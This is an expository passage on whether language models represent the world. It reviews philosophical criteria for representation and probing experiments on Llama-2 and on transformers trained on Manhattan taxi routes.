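Philosophers have tried to say what separates a representation from a mere correlation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria, with an experiment to test each. The hidden states must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for a hidden state to misrepresent the property.

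A probe tests the first. If Z is the property and h the hidden state, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. With 200 equally likely countries, H(Z) is 7.6 bits, and a country probe with an expected loss of 1 bit shows that the hidden states carry at least 6.6. (The criteria assume a finite set of labels, so coordinates would have to go into bins.)

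Testing whether a model uses a decodable property requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain and leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, after an intervention removes a city's location, the model should assign similar probabilities to several countries when asked where the city is. If it stops naming countries at all, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

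To test for error, the researcher takes a question that the model gets wrong, corrects the hidden state until the probes output the true value, and checks whether the answer improves. Chen and colleagues came close to this test with their edits to GPT-Neo, and correcting the cities' locations hardly improved its answers. By Harding's standards, the case that models represent places is good on information, unsettled on use and weak on error.

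Later authors dispute parts of this scheme. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to a task, because the same hidden state could then represent a city's location when the model names the city's country but not when it writes a story. It also drops the error criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds redundant for its own purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing something only requires carrying information about it, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world. On that view, a good probe would be enough to show that a language model represents the world, and also that GloVe does.

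Williams starts from structural match instead. Almost any structure can be mapped onto some other, so a match counts only if the system's use of it explains the system's success. One version of this requirement, which Williams takes from Lee and Calder, is that success should depend on how close the match is. If Llama-2 meets this requirement, it should answer questions about distance better in regions where its internal map is more accurate, even among places that texts mention equally often.

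### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A street network is a cleaner test because researchers know the true map and control all the data the model is given. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models from scratch on shortest paths and others on random walks, with each route written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions.

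Nearly every next turn that the models predicted was legal, but Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why this proves little. In the game, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, and a "compression" score measures how far the model's output meets this condition. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Finally, they reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. This map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and they concluded that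 the models were very far from recovering the real map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) then examined the hidden states of the same models. The last two rows of this table come from that paper.

| Test | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe names the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
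| Valid routes with 10% forced detours | 6% | 100% |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The random-walk model had an accurate map and used it. Beckmann and colleagues let the taxi reach an intersection next to its destination, then edited the hidden state to place the taxi at a different neighbouring intersection. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model chose the turn that was right for the new position, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. They also found a direction-to-goal signal. Removing it left the turns legal, but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

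The model failed largely because it lost track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of the hidden state, so their signals overlap. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another can dominate. Reinforcing the true position after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but many compression failures remained.

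The original conclusion still holds for the shortest-path model. The model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe identified its current intersection 91% of the time, yet few intersections could be decoded reliably. Both probing results can be true if busy intersections dominate the 91% average. A linear probe therefore scored high on average both for this model, whose map was poor, and for another whose map was excellent.

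A probe could also read latitude and longitude from the random-walk model's intersection signals, with an R² of 0.988 on intersections left out of the fitting. Beckmann and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the model uses these coordinates. It demonstrably uses the identity of the intersection, the legal turns there and the direction of the goal. Llama-2 might likewise rely on a town's country and which towns are nearby, without using the coordinates that a probe reads.

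### What would count for and against

| Position | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 has a map, at least as an ingredient of a world model | A search without coordinates finds overlapping reference points at several scales | Separate country and region features account for all the decoding |
| The model doesn't use its map for inference | Editing a city's location, in early as well as late layers, leaves its stated distances unchanged | Distances and directions to many cities change together, as one new location requires |
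| Word associations are enough to explain the decoding | Statistics from the model's own training text order towns as well as its hidden states do | The hidden states place towns correctly where vocabulary points elsewhere, as for Réunion |
| Absorbing text patterns is how the model acquires a map it uses | Retraining on text with altered patterns shifts the map and the model's answers together | The map shifts and the answers stay the same |

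Some of these positions are compatible. Llama-2 could have learned its map entirely from word associations and still use it to work out which of two cities is closer.
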